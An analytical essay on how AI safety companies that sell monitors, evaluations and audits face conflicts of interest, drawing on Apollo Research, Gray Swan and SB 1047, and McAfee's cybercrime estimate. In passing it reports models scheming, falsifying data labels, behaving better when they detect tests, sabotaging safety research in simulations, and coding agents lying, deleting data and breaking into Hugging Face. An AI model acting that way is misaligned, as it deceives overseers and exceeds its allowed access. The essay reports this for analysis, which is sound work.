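# How AI safety companies can profit from the risks they warn about: conflicts of interest in selling safety tools and audits to AI developers

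## What is sold to AI developers as safety, and where does the conflict of interest lie?

Safety-tools companies sell products or services for finding, measuring or reducing the risks of AI systems. Their customers include AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, and in particular frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable. Several safety-tools companies also warn the public that advanced AI is dangerous. This creates a conflict of interest, because they gain both when people fear AI and when the developer paying them likes the result, and these gains could bias judgments that others rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the outside bodies dedicated to testing frontier models for safety had only a few hundred full-time employees in total.

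Apollo Research is a useful example because it does nearly everything the trade does. Since 2023 it has warned about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to do what its developers want. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, models that scheme pose some of the most dangerous risks of AI. In 2026 the organisation became a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh profit alongside a public purpose named in its charter. In February it announced Watcher, a program that monitors coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. The announcement, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), describes coding agents that lie to their users, delete data and open security holes before presenting the product. In November Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months,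 investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and publish two reports.

The same company describes a danger, offers software to guard against it and reports on how a developer is handling it. The customers differ somewhat, because Watcher is for companies that use coding agents, while the reports are about a company that makes them.

### Tools, evaluations, audits and certificates

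Safety tools are software that customers run themselves. A tool may be a monitor like Watcher, a program that attacks a model to find its weak points (red-teaming), or an interpretability tool, used to study what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In September 2026, for example, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in six environments over three days. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

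An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. It covers the organisation as well as the model, so an auditor may need to read internal documents and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues set a demanding standard, which includes deep access to non-public information, and concluded that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. The closest example they found was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. They counted that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

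Certification goes one step further, with a body formally declaring that a product or company meets a published standard. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews with professional AI assessors, gives the Underwriters Laboratories mark on a toaster as the model and finds no such recognised mark for AI. In it, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains that the term "AI audit" has become so loaded that listeners can hardly tell what the speaker means.

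The conflict of interest differs between safety tools and audits because bad work harms different people. A monitor that misses dangerous actions hurts the company that bought it, whereas a lenient audit may suit the buyer and harm the insurers, regulators and users who read the report without paying for it. Those readers are the "others" in the definition of a conflict of interest.

That definition describes a person's position and doesn't imply misconduct. A house surveyor paid by the seller has a conflict of interest on every job, even when his report is accurate. Misconduct would be an act, such as leaving out damp in the cellar. Evidence of the conflict is therefore not evidence that a report is false, and a clean record doesn't remove the conflict. The surveyor may also be biased without noticing it, which is why professions that rely on outside checks regulate the conflict itself rather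 than waiting for misconduct. Sullivan expects a "perception of loss of impartiality" whenever the party being examined pays.

Outside assessors are a remedy for a conflict of interest within AI developers. A developer's own safety team is under pressure to approve a model in time for its release, a conflict that Brundage and colleagues call structural. An outside firm has no release date to meet, but whether it is independent of the developer depends on how it makes its money.

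### The market in late 2026

*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo, argues that some safety work can make a profit and still reduce extreme risks, and lists Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) as companies that already do such work. Brundage and colleagues name Haize Labs and Gray Swan as specialists in testing whether a model's safeguards hold against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The evaluators in the last two rows of the table have other sources of money. METR relies mainly on donations, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, relies on public funds.

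| Body | What it offers | To whom | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Watcher; evaluations for scheming | Companies that run coding agents; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta | Business customers for Watcher; OpenAI offers all its assessors pay |
| Goodfire | Interpretability tools, and researchers to use them | Developers, among them OpenAI | Customers |
| Irregular | Tests of models' hacking skills; security products | Developers, among them OpenAI | Customers |
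| Gray Swan | Red-teaming and computer security | Developers | Customers |
| Haize Labs | Tests of safeguards | Developers | Customers |
| AIUC | Standards and insurance for AI risks | Businesses that rely on AI models | Policyholders |
| METR | Published evaluations and reviews | The public, governments and developers | Donors; developers supply free computing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government tests of frontier models | Government and the public | The British state |

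For Goodfire, Irregular, Gray Swan, Haize Labs and AIUC, the last column gives only the likely kind of payer. How their income divides between frontier developers, other customers and investors is unconfirmed.

METR and the UK institute can test frontier models without fees from the developers because they have other funding. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It can afford long experiments of its own choosing. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It turns down money from AI companies and gifts from employees of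 frontier developers, but it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", which means free use of the developers' models.

An organisation's legal form is a poor guide to what it offers AI developers and to its conflicts of interest. Transluce is a non-profit, yet it has a product called Docent for analysing how AI agents behave. In November 2026 it also agreed to a six-week assessment inside OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

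There are also very few frontier AI developers to sell to. Of the eighteen assessments that Apollo Research lists between August 2024 and October 2026, thirteen concern models by OpenAI. The list does not include payments, so it measures how much Apollo depends on OpenAI's cooperation, not its money. Financial rule-makers typically start to worry about an auditor's independence when one client provides 10 or 15% of the auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors could stay below that share, given how few developers there are to audit.

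### What counts as payment

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when a developer pays its own assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the results. The last condition rules out paying directly for a favorable result, but an assessor may still believe that the next contract depends on how this one turns out.

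Developers can also give assessors free computing. OpenAI may compensate them with credits for using its models, and METR has received free tokens. Large evaluations use a lot of computing, so credits can cover a bill the assessor would otherwise have to pay.

Evaluators depend on AI developers for access to models. An evaluator that cannot test a model before release can report little that an ordinary user could not find out, and the developer decides who gets access and how much. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to submit research for written approval before they publish it. Some critics found the terms too restrictive for the assessments inside OpenAI that began in November 2026. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no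 assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. That may well happen, but the prospect of more access could also give assessors a reason to avoid displeasing OpenAI.

Part ownership (equity) in a developer ties a person's wealth to the company's success. Many experts on frontier AI hold equity, often because they used to work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly holding equity in the company under audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose it, because a total ban might leave too few qualified people. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period before anyone moves between evaluator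 and developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods among its protocols.

Acquisition is the largest payment a safety company can receive from a developer, and the hardest to see in advance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organizations now working inside OpenAI, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is accurate, the refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but the price also shows founders and investors at other safety companies how much they might one day collect from a developer they assess.

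### Two opposite pulls

Public fear of AI raises the demand for safety work. Legislators who worry about scheming may require tests for it, and businesses that worry about their coding agents may buy monitors. This gives companies that sell safety work an incentive for threat inflation, which means making a danger sound larger or more certain than the evidence supports. They have this incentive even when their warnings are sound. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests on a finished model come too late, and that only evaluators with employee-level access could catch problems that arise during development. Its example was the break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The argument is good, and many people with nothing to sell have made parts of it. In the same post, Apollo reported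 that it had taken steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator, and seven weeks later it announced its pilot at OpenAI.

Individual clients create the opposite incentive, which is to report more favourably than the evidence warrants (leniency bias). A developer that commissions a report wants to show it to customers, insurers and regulators, and it decides whether the assessor gets another contract and further access. The assessor can favour the developer without writing anything false, by choosing an easier test, accepting a shorter testing window or placing a bad result deep in a long report.

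Apollo Research's published record does not suggest that it has given in to this conflict of interest. In May 2025 it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rate of 0.17% was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model had remarked in 41 to 51% of samples that it might be under test. Still, readers cannot tell from published reports what a firm with nothing at stake would have written.

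Threat inflation and leniency bias do not cancel out, because they affect different statements. Threat inflation affects statements about AI in general, and leniency bias affects statements about a named client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true danger is 5 on a scale of 10, both for frontier models as a group and for one client's model. A company with both biases rates the group at 7 and the client's model at 3. The ratings average to the correct figure, but a legislator who reads the general warning overrates the danger by two points, and a hospital that reads the report on the client's model underrates it by two.

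The two errors can reinforce each other, because a reassuring report on one model becomes more valuable to its developer as people grow more afraid of AI models in general.

A safety company could exaggerate the general level of danger and flatter every client without contradicting itself, because evaluators tend to report comparisons between models. Apollo Research, for example, found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baseline models, and it reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. There are honest reasons to report comparisons, since the difference between two models is far easier to measure than the absolute chance of a catastrophe. But a finding that each model is no worse than the last is consistent with any general level of danger.

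A safety company's incentives to please developers and to publicize risks conflict when a finding about a named developer is also the best evidence for the company's general warning. In December 2024 Apollo reported that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming and had schemed in tests, and TIME and MIT Technology Review covered Apollo's findings that year. A firm with such a result has to weigh the developer's displeasure against the attention. The displeasure probably matters more to a firm that depends on fees from three or four developers, and the attention to one that sells monitors to thousands of businesses. Apollo now does both kinds of work. It assesses Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and its monitor works out of the box with their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, according to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*.

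## How does a warning about AI risk turn into revenue?

Anyone can read a warning about AI for free, so the company that issues it earns money only if the warning changes what other people buy or require. A warning can do that by making people think some harm is more likely. A worried business may buy protection. Its insurer or a large customer may insist on an outside check before signing a contract. Legislators may make the check compulsory, and then AI developers must pay for it even if they aren't worried.

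### What a worried buyer will pay

A buyer who cares only about average costs will pay at most the loss that it expects a safety tool to prevent:

Willingness to pay = perceived probability of harm × loss × share of the risk removed

Suppose a company would lose $200 million if its coding agents leaked customer data, and a monitor cuts the chance of a leak by 25%. Managers who put the chance of a leak without the monitor at 1% a year would pay up to $0.5 million a year for it (0.01 × $200 million × 0.25). If a warning persuades them that the chance is 3%, they would pay up to $1.5 million, whether or not 3% is accurate and even though the monitor works no better than before.

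Whether the warning helped the company depends on that missing number, the true chance of a leak. If it is 3%, managers who believed it was 1% would, without the warning, have turned down a $1 million monitor worth $1.5 million. If it is 1%, they may now pay $1 million a year too much. They would have trouble finding out which is true, since even at 3% a leak happens only about once in 33 years.

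A seller can also overstate the loss or the share of the risk that its product removes. Because the three quantities are multiplied together, overstating each by 50% raises the acceptable price to almost 3.4 times the correct one.

The formula includes only the buyer's own losses. If a model helped terrorists start a pandemic, its developer could lose at most everything it owns, however many people died. Warnings about human extinction therefore do little to raise what a business will voluntarily pay, and they bring in money mainly when they lead to laws or grants. Warnings about leaked data and deleted files are better for selling tools, because the customer bears those losses.

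A general warning about AI raises demand for every seller's safety products. When a small company tells the public that AI is dangerous, much of the new demand goes to its competitors, so it gains more by publicising the particular danger that its own product detects.

The computer-security industry is a larger example, because investors can buy shares in many of its companies within minutes of a warning. *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* (Castellano, 2026) describes how warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents exceeding their limits made cybersecurity shares surge in September 2026. In October, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, predicted a wave of break-ins through newly discovered software flaws. *CrowdStrike's CEO Says a Wave of Cyber Attacks Are Coming* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that investors rewarded the forecast immediately,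 and asks whether they were responding to a real threat or a vendor's sales pitch.

Sales rose as well as share prices. Blake (2026), in *AI Cyberattack Fears Drive CrowdStrike's 20.5% Stock Surge*, reported that CrowdStrike added a record $333 million of yearly subscription revenue in one quarter, 51% more than in the same quarter a year earlier. But sales figures don't show whether customers bought out of fear or need. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in July, and customers who bought more protection in 2026 may have judged the danger correctly. AI news doesn't always help the sellers, either. Shares of the thirteen large security companies tracked by Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, fell in a selloff in April before reaching a 64.4% gain for the year by early November.

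### Insurers, customers and laws

Insurance can lead companies to pay for safety checks even if their managers think the danger is imaginary. Suppose an insurer covers the $200 million loss from a leak. If it puts the chance of a leak at 1% a year, it must charge at least $2 million a year to break even. If a warning persuades it that the chance is 3%, it must charge at least $6 million. A check that removes a quarter of the risk would justify a discount of $0.5 million in the first case and $1.5 million in the second, and the policyholder will pay for the check to get the discount.

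Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects demand for AI audits to grow. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) lists the sources of demand he sees. Large businesses may want assurance about the models they buy, and insurers may refuse to cover a company that relies on AI until it has an audit. Investors putting billions of dollars into a developer may want to know what could go wrong, and governments may require audits.

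AVERI's donors include AIUC, an AI insurer that also writes standards. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC donated because it saw the value of audits for checking compliance with its standards. A standard is worth more to the company that wrote it if someone checks whether customers meet it, so AIUC has a commercial reason to want audits to become more common.

The gift is weak evidence of bias at AVERI. The institute had raised $7.5 million from at least eight funders and from employees of frontier developers, and Kahn doesn't say how much came from AIUC. AVERI doesn't conduct audits, so it can't earn fees from them. An insurer that pays claims also has a reason to want strict audits, since lenient ones would lead it to underprice the risks it covers. Still, Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, the most detailed case for such audits, to coincide with AVERI's launch, and the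 paper's readers should know who helps fund the institute.

A legal requirement is the most dependable source of revenue, because developers must then buy audits whether or not they believe the warnings. They will pay up to what breaking the law would cost them. Some laws also require auditors to be licensed, which limits competition. A company that sells safety checks can therefore gain more by persuading one legislature than by persuading many customers.

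### The trillion-dollar estimate

Legislators want to know how much harm a new law would prevent, and companies that sell protection can often give them an estimate. In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee said that data theft and cybercrime had cost businesses worldwide more than $1 trillion in 2008. President Obama used the number that May in his first major speech on cybersecurity. In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency, cited it while urging Congress to pass a cybersecurity law.

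Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), reporting for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, traced the origin of the trillion-dollar figure. McAfee had commissioned a survey of about 1,000 executives, and researchers at Purdue University had analysed the answers. The companies surveyed estimated that they had lost intellectual property worth an average of $4.6 million each, or $4.6 billion in total. The resulting report did not include the trillion-dollar figure. A group of technology, marketing and sales officials at McAfee calculated it for the press release by multiplying the average loss by the number of similar companies in the countries studied. To reach a trillion dollars, they must have scaled up the survey's total roughly 200 times, assuming that companies outside the survey had lost as much as those in it.

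Eugene Spafford, who led the work at Purdue, told ProPublica that the estimate had appalled him. His colleague Jackie Rees Ulmer saw it in a draft of the press release a few days before publication and raised concerns. She was almost certain she had called it unsupportable, but McAfee's spokesman said Purdue had never told the company that. McAfee stood by the estimate and said it worked with universities to keep its reports unbiased.

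Purdue's name seems to have made the trillion-dollar estimate much more credible. Melissa Hathaway, who led the White House review that cited it, told the reporters she had been comfortable with the figure because it appeared to come from Purdue's researchers. She stopped using it after looking into it further. McAfee had benefited from the university's reputation even though the university hadn't made the calculation.

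Public bodies also spread bad numbers. Alexander credited Symantec, a competitor of McAfee, with an estimate that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year. Maass and Rajagopalan found that Symantec had only repeated the figure, citing a paper that didn't contain it. They traced it to the FBI, which pointed to a document crediting the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI.

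Such estimates tend to be too high even when nobody intends it, as Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Mistakes don't cancel out, because no one can report a loss below zero, while there is no upper limit on an exaggeration. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each reported dollar adds $200,000 to the national total. One person who wrongly claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

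The problem is worse for cybercrime because few people are victims and a handful of them bear most of the losses. If 2% of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 people reaches about 20 of them. If their losses are as unequal as American wealth, about half of the estimated losses will come from one person. False answers also distort the results more when victims are rare. If 1% of the population are victims and 1% are habitual liars, up to half of the reported victims may be fictional. Victims may also be more likely to respond than other people, and if they are five times as likely, the survey will find about five times too many of them.

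One of Florêncio and Herley's examples comes from the US Federal Trade Commission, which sells no software. In its 2006 identity theft survey of about 5,000 people, the agency threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The upward error can therefore occur without a profit motive, but the profit motive affects how hard people look for it. The agency checked its largest answers, whereas McAfee's marketing staff had little reason to look for a flaw in a number that helped sell their products.

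Two companies with the same interest could also arrive at very different figures. Communications of the ACM's *Cybercrime* cites both Symantec's later estimate of $110 billion a year and McAfee's $1 trillion. International Business Times' *Global Cost Of Hacking Exaggerated* reports that a subsequent study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found numerous flaws in the method behind the $1 trillion estimate. Those flaws don't show that cybercrime is a minor problem, and Maass and Rajagopalan acknowledged that the true costs might exceed even the highest estimates.

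Estimates of catastrophic AI risk rest on less evidence than McAfee's did, because there have been no AI catastrophes whose victims researchers could survey. Safety companies can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but getting from that rate to the chance of a disaster takes a much bolder extrapolation than multiplying by 200. Apollo Research was more careful about extrapolating than McAfee when it declined to conclude much from GPT-6 Astra's low rate of misbehavior.

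### Gray Swan and California's SB 1047

A 2024 dispute over AI legislation in California involved Dan Hendrycks, who founded and directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that warns that AI could cause human extinction. He also co-founded Gray Swan, the red-teaming and AI security company.

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill would have required developers of powerful AI models to adopt safeguards against critical harms. A later version would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026. CAIS's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, and Gray Swan opened to the public on 16 July.

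Three days later, Gorrell made the accusation in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024), an article on the news site Pirate Wires. One copy is dated 19 June, but the article mentions Hendrycks's testimony of 2 July, so the date on Pirate Wires' own site, 19 July, must be correct. Gorrell argued that CAIS's lobbying arm had effectively written the bill and that Hendrycks could profit from the market it would create. He added that Gray Swan could gain power over the whole AI sector if its tools came to define what counted as safe.

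Hendrycks had already answered part of this online. He wrote that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm such as PwC performs, which checks whether a developer did what it said it did. Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Gorrell replied in the Pirate Wires article that an accounting firm would still need test data, and that a tool like Gray Swan's Shade could supply it. As for who wrote the bill, Nathan Calvin of the lobbying arm had said in May that his organisation gave technical advice, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions.

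On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on SB 1047, that its business didn't depend on the bill, and that "we are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company". It also announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which told the story from the side of the bill's supporters, valued the stake at about $20 million.

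California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Hendrycks kept the same policy on money afterwards. When he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI that November, he said that he held no equity and that the job paid $12 a year (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). His role advising Musk's company xAI paid $1.

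Gorrell was right about the incentive, because a law that requires audits raises demand for testing tools, no matter who signs the audits. Gray Swan promised not to design products for the bill's audits, but developers could still have used Shade to prepare for them. However, Gorrell had no evidence that the stake had influenced Hendrycks's view of the bill. When Hendrycks had to choose, he gave up the shares and kept backing the bill, which is evidence against that influence.

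Divesting removed his financial interest, though he still had a founder's attachment to the company. Gray Swan had launched with one of the bill's leading advocates as a shareholder. He divested only after the public accusation, and the company announced the change six days after the article. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can know how much business it would have brought Gray Swan.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

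Critics of AI safety advocates often borrow a theory from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed regulations as a government economist, Yandle was surprised to find that some companies feared losing costly rules. He explained this using the laws that closed American bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because they profited when their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and regulators were content with rules that were easy to administer.

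Yandle later called the idea "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. He applied it to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* (2024), using the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Yandle allowed that the motive might be altruistic, but pointed out that licensing would favour a company already in the market and able to help write the standards.

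The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers theory to safety researchers in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups. He also wrote that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". He argued that some apparent Baptists were bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets paid them to attack AI.

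Others have made the same charge against Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In 2026 Altman made the accusation himself, comparing Anthropic's promotion of its Mythos model to building a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

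In August 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's approach after the investor Gavin Baker criticised it on a podcast that David Sacks co-hosted. Amodei argued that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier developers and favour their smaller competitors, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or little spending on training. If that description is right, those rules do the opposite of what Yandle's bootleggers wanted. The charge of regulatory capture also fits SB 1047 poorly, since OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed the bill.

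Neither reply rules out a conflict of interest at a company that sells safety tools. Exemptions for small developers cost it little revenue, because its richest customers are the large developers that the rules cover. The company also doesn't need a law to close its competitors, as the bootleggers did, because it can profit by selling developers the tools they need to comply. It makes the moral case for regulation, like the Baptists, and stands to profit from it, like the bootleggers. Outsiders rarely get to see whether such a company would keep making that case without the income. Hendrycks's divestment was unusual because it let them see whether he would.

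Yandle's theory explains why some laws pass and last, but it doesn't tell us whether they are good laws. The Baptists may have been right about alcohol. The theory also doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that such alliances "need not be cynical".

### How much weight a seller's warning deserves

People who understand a danger well are often best placed to build a remedy, so some of those who warn about it will also sell one. A structural engineer who finds a crack in a bridge may also run a firm that repairs bridges. Thomas Rid, a cybersecurity scholar at King's College London, told Maass and Rajagopalan that Symantec's threat analysis was outstanding and that the company had a vested interest in making the world look more dangerous. Ignoring everyone who sells a remedy would mean ignoring much of the available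 expertise.

Expertise doesn't excuse every seller, though. The people who exposed the trillion-dollar estimate were also experts, and most of them had no security software to sell. Independent experts' agreement with a seller's warning is better evidence than the seller's own confidence. Many AI researchers without safety products have warned of catastrophe, so it is hard to explain the general warning as a sales pitch. The charge of threat inflation is stronger against a particular number or product.

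The people who make this accusation have interests too, often larger ones. TIME reported that when Andreessen published his essay, his firm had backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. By comparison, Gray Swan's contract with the British government, which Gorrell cited as a sign of its growing influence, was worth about £129,000. During the fight over SB 1047, Lovely (2024) complained in The Nation that AI's leading industrialists ask for regulation until somebody tries to regulate them. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called Sacks's accusation a convenient line for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

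AI developers can profit as much from reassuring customers as safety companies can from warning them. A developer that persuades customers that a 3% risk is only 1% cuts what they will pay for the monitor from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. It may also sell them more AI and avoid an audit. Buyers therefore can't escape biased estimates by listening only to the developer, though the safety company's figure may still be wrong.

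A seller's warning should move a listener less than the same warning from someone with nothing to gain. Suppose a listener initially thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that an expert with no product to sell would warn about 90% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones (these numbers are invented). By Bayes' rule, this expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. An expert who profits from alarm might warn about 90% of real dangers and 30% of imaginary ones, so their warning should raise the estimate to only 25%. A warning from a salesman who warned equally often about real and imaginary dangers would leave it at 10%.

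A seller's warning is evidence against a danger only if the seller somehow warns more often about imaginary dangers than real ones. How much to discount the warning depends on how often the seller has given false alarms, which a listener can estimate only from the seller's earlier forecasts.

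## How does a record of correct predictions become something a company can sell?

A company whose past warnings came true can expect people to take its next one more seriously. This credibility, or predictive reputation, is worth money because customers come to believe that the company seldom gives false alarms. In the last example, that belief would raise their estimate of the danger after a warning from 25% to 50%. Customers who pay in proportion to the danger they perceive would then pay twice as much for the same product.

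Buyers also use the record to judge quality they can't see directly. A security manager choosing a monitor for coding agents can't easily count the dangerous actions each one would miss, but can quickly find out which company was writing about deceptive models in 2023. Investors have even less evidence to judge by when a company has no sales yet.

### Trading in names

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models the sale of a reputation like this, using a firm whose only asset is its name. Customers can't see whether the people running the firm are good at the job, so they judge it by how its past work turned out. When the owners leave, they sell the name to newcomers without customers noticing. A respected name lets a newcomer charge more from the first day, so newcomers will pay for it. In a later version of the model, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price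 of the name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

Tadelis proved that there is no stable outcome in which only competent newcomers buy good names. *Observable Reputation Trading* (Hakenes and Peitz, 2006) explains why. A competent newcomer can earn a good name by doing good work, but an incompetent one can only buy one. Incompetent newcomers therefore have a strong reason to bid, and they end up with some of the good names.

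In Tadelis's model, names can be sold only while customers can't fully see who owns them. If customers saw every sale, they would judge each new owner afresh, and nobody would pay for a name. Hakenes and Peitz described conditions under which a reputation survives an open sale, using the example of a German doctor's practice. Patients notice when a new doctor takes over, yet practices with many privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees, still sell at a premium. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, patients learn how good a doctor is after one treatment. A bad doctor would soon lose the most valuable patients, so a good doctor is willing to pay more for the practice, and patients can reasonably trust whoever bought it.

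This works only because patients find out quickly. A safety company's customers may go years without learning whether its tools work, so a bad owner could keep those customers for much longer. Tadelis's model probably fits safety companies better.

Suppose the three researchers behind a safety company's best forecasts leave for other jobs. The company keeps its name, its papers and its list of correct predictions, but loses the judgment that produced them. Customers who notice may pay less, and the rest will keep paying the old price. A sale to a large developer would make headlines, so customers could reassess the company, but they are more likely to miss the departure of a few senior staff. Tadelis's result also suggests caution about who buys a safety company, because a developer that can't earn a reputation for safety has the most to gain from acquiring a company that has one. Reassuringly,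 founders can train their successors before they leave, a possibility the model omits.

### How Apollo Research got from a warning to a product

When Apollo Research launched in 2023, it argued that scheming, which it then called strategic deception, would play a crucial part in many AI catastrophes. It had a team of eight and was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget. It was already considering becoming a public benefit corporation, and it listed auditing, red-teaming and interpretability tools as services it might sell. It said it was "wary of the potentially misaligned incentives of this path" and would ideally be funded by donations or public money.

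Apollo then looked for the behaviour it had warned about. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it showed officials a language model that deceived its user under pressure. The BBC and Bloomberg covered the demonstration, and the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission mentioned it in a speech. By its first anniversary, Apollo had raised funds from seven philanthropic sources and won two commercial contracts (Apollo Research, 2024). But fundraising had taken up much of its leaders' time, and some of the people it wanted to hire had gone to industry because it could not match their salaries.

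After reporting that OpenAI's o1 had schemed in tests, Apollo worked with OpenAI on a larger study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such actions in models from three developers, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

These results confirmed part of the 2023 warning. Some caution is needed because Apollo designed many of the tests that supported its own forecast, but OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating a fault in its own models. The catastrophe itself hasn't happened, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that models then in use could suddenly start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

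Apollo also predicted in 2023 that sufficiently capable models would be able to fool every test of their behaviour. By 2025, models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did. The prediction is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, because it cast doubt on behavioural tests, one of Apollo's main lines of work. But it also supported Apollo's case for deeper access to developers' models.

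On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). It cited growing demand and said of frontier AI safety that "we actively intend to build out and shape this market". The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit, at a value assessed by an outside firm. Donors had paid for much of the research, so a price set too low would have handed part of their gift to private shareholders. Apollo published neither the amount nor the name of the valuer, so outsiders can't check the price. The company also raised a seed round, the first large sale of shares to investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y. Investors offered more money than Apollo accepted.

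In Tadelis's terms, the name was transferred, but this happened publicly and Marius Hobbhahn remained chief executive, so customers had little reason to trust the name less.

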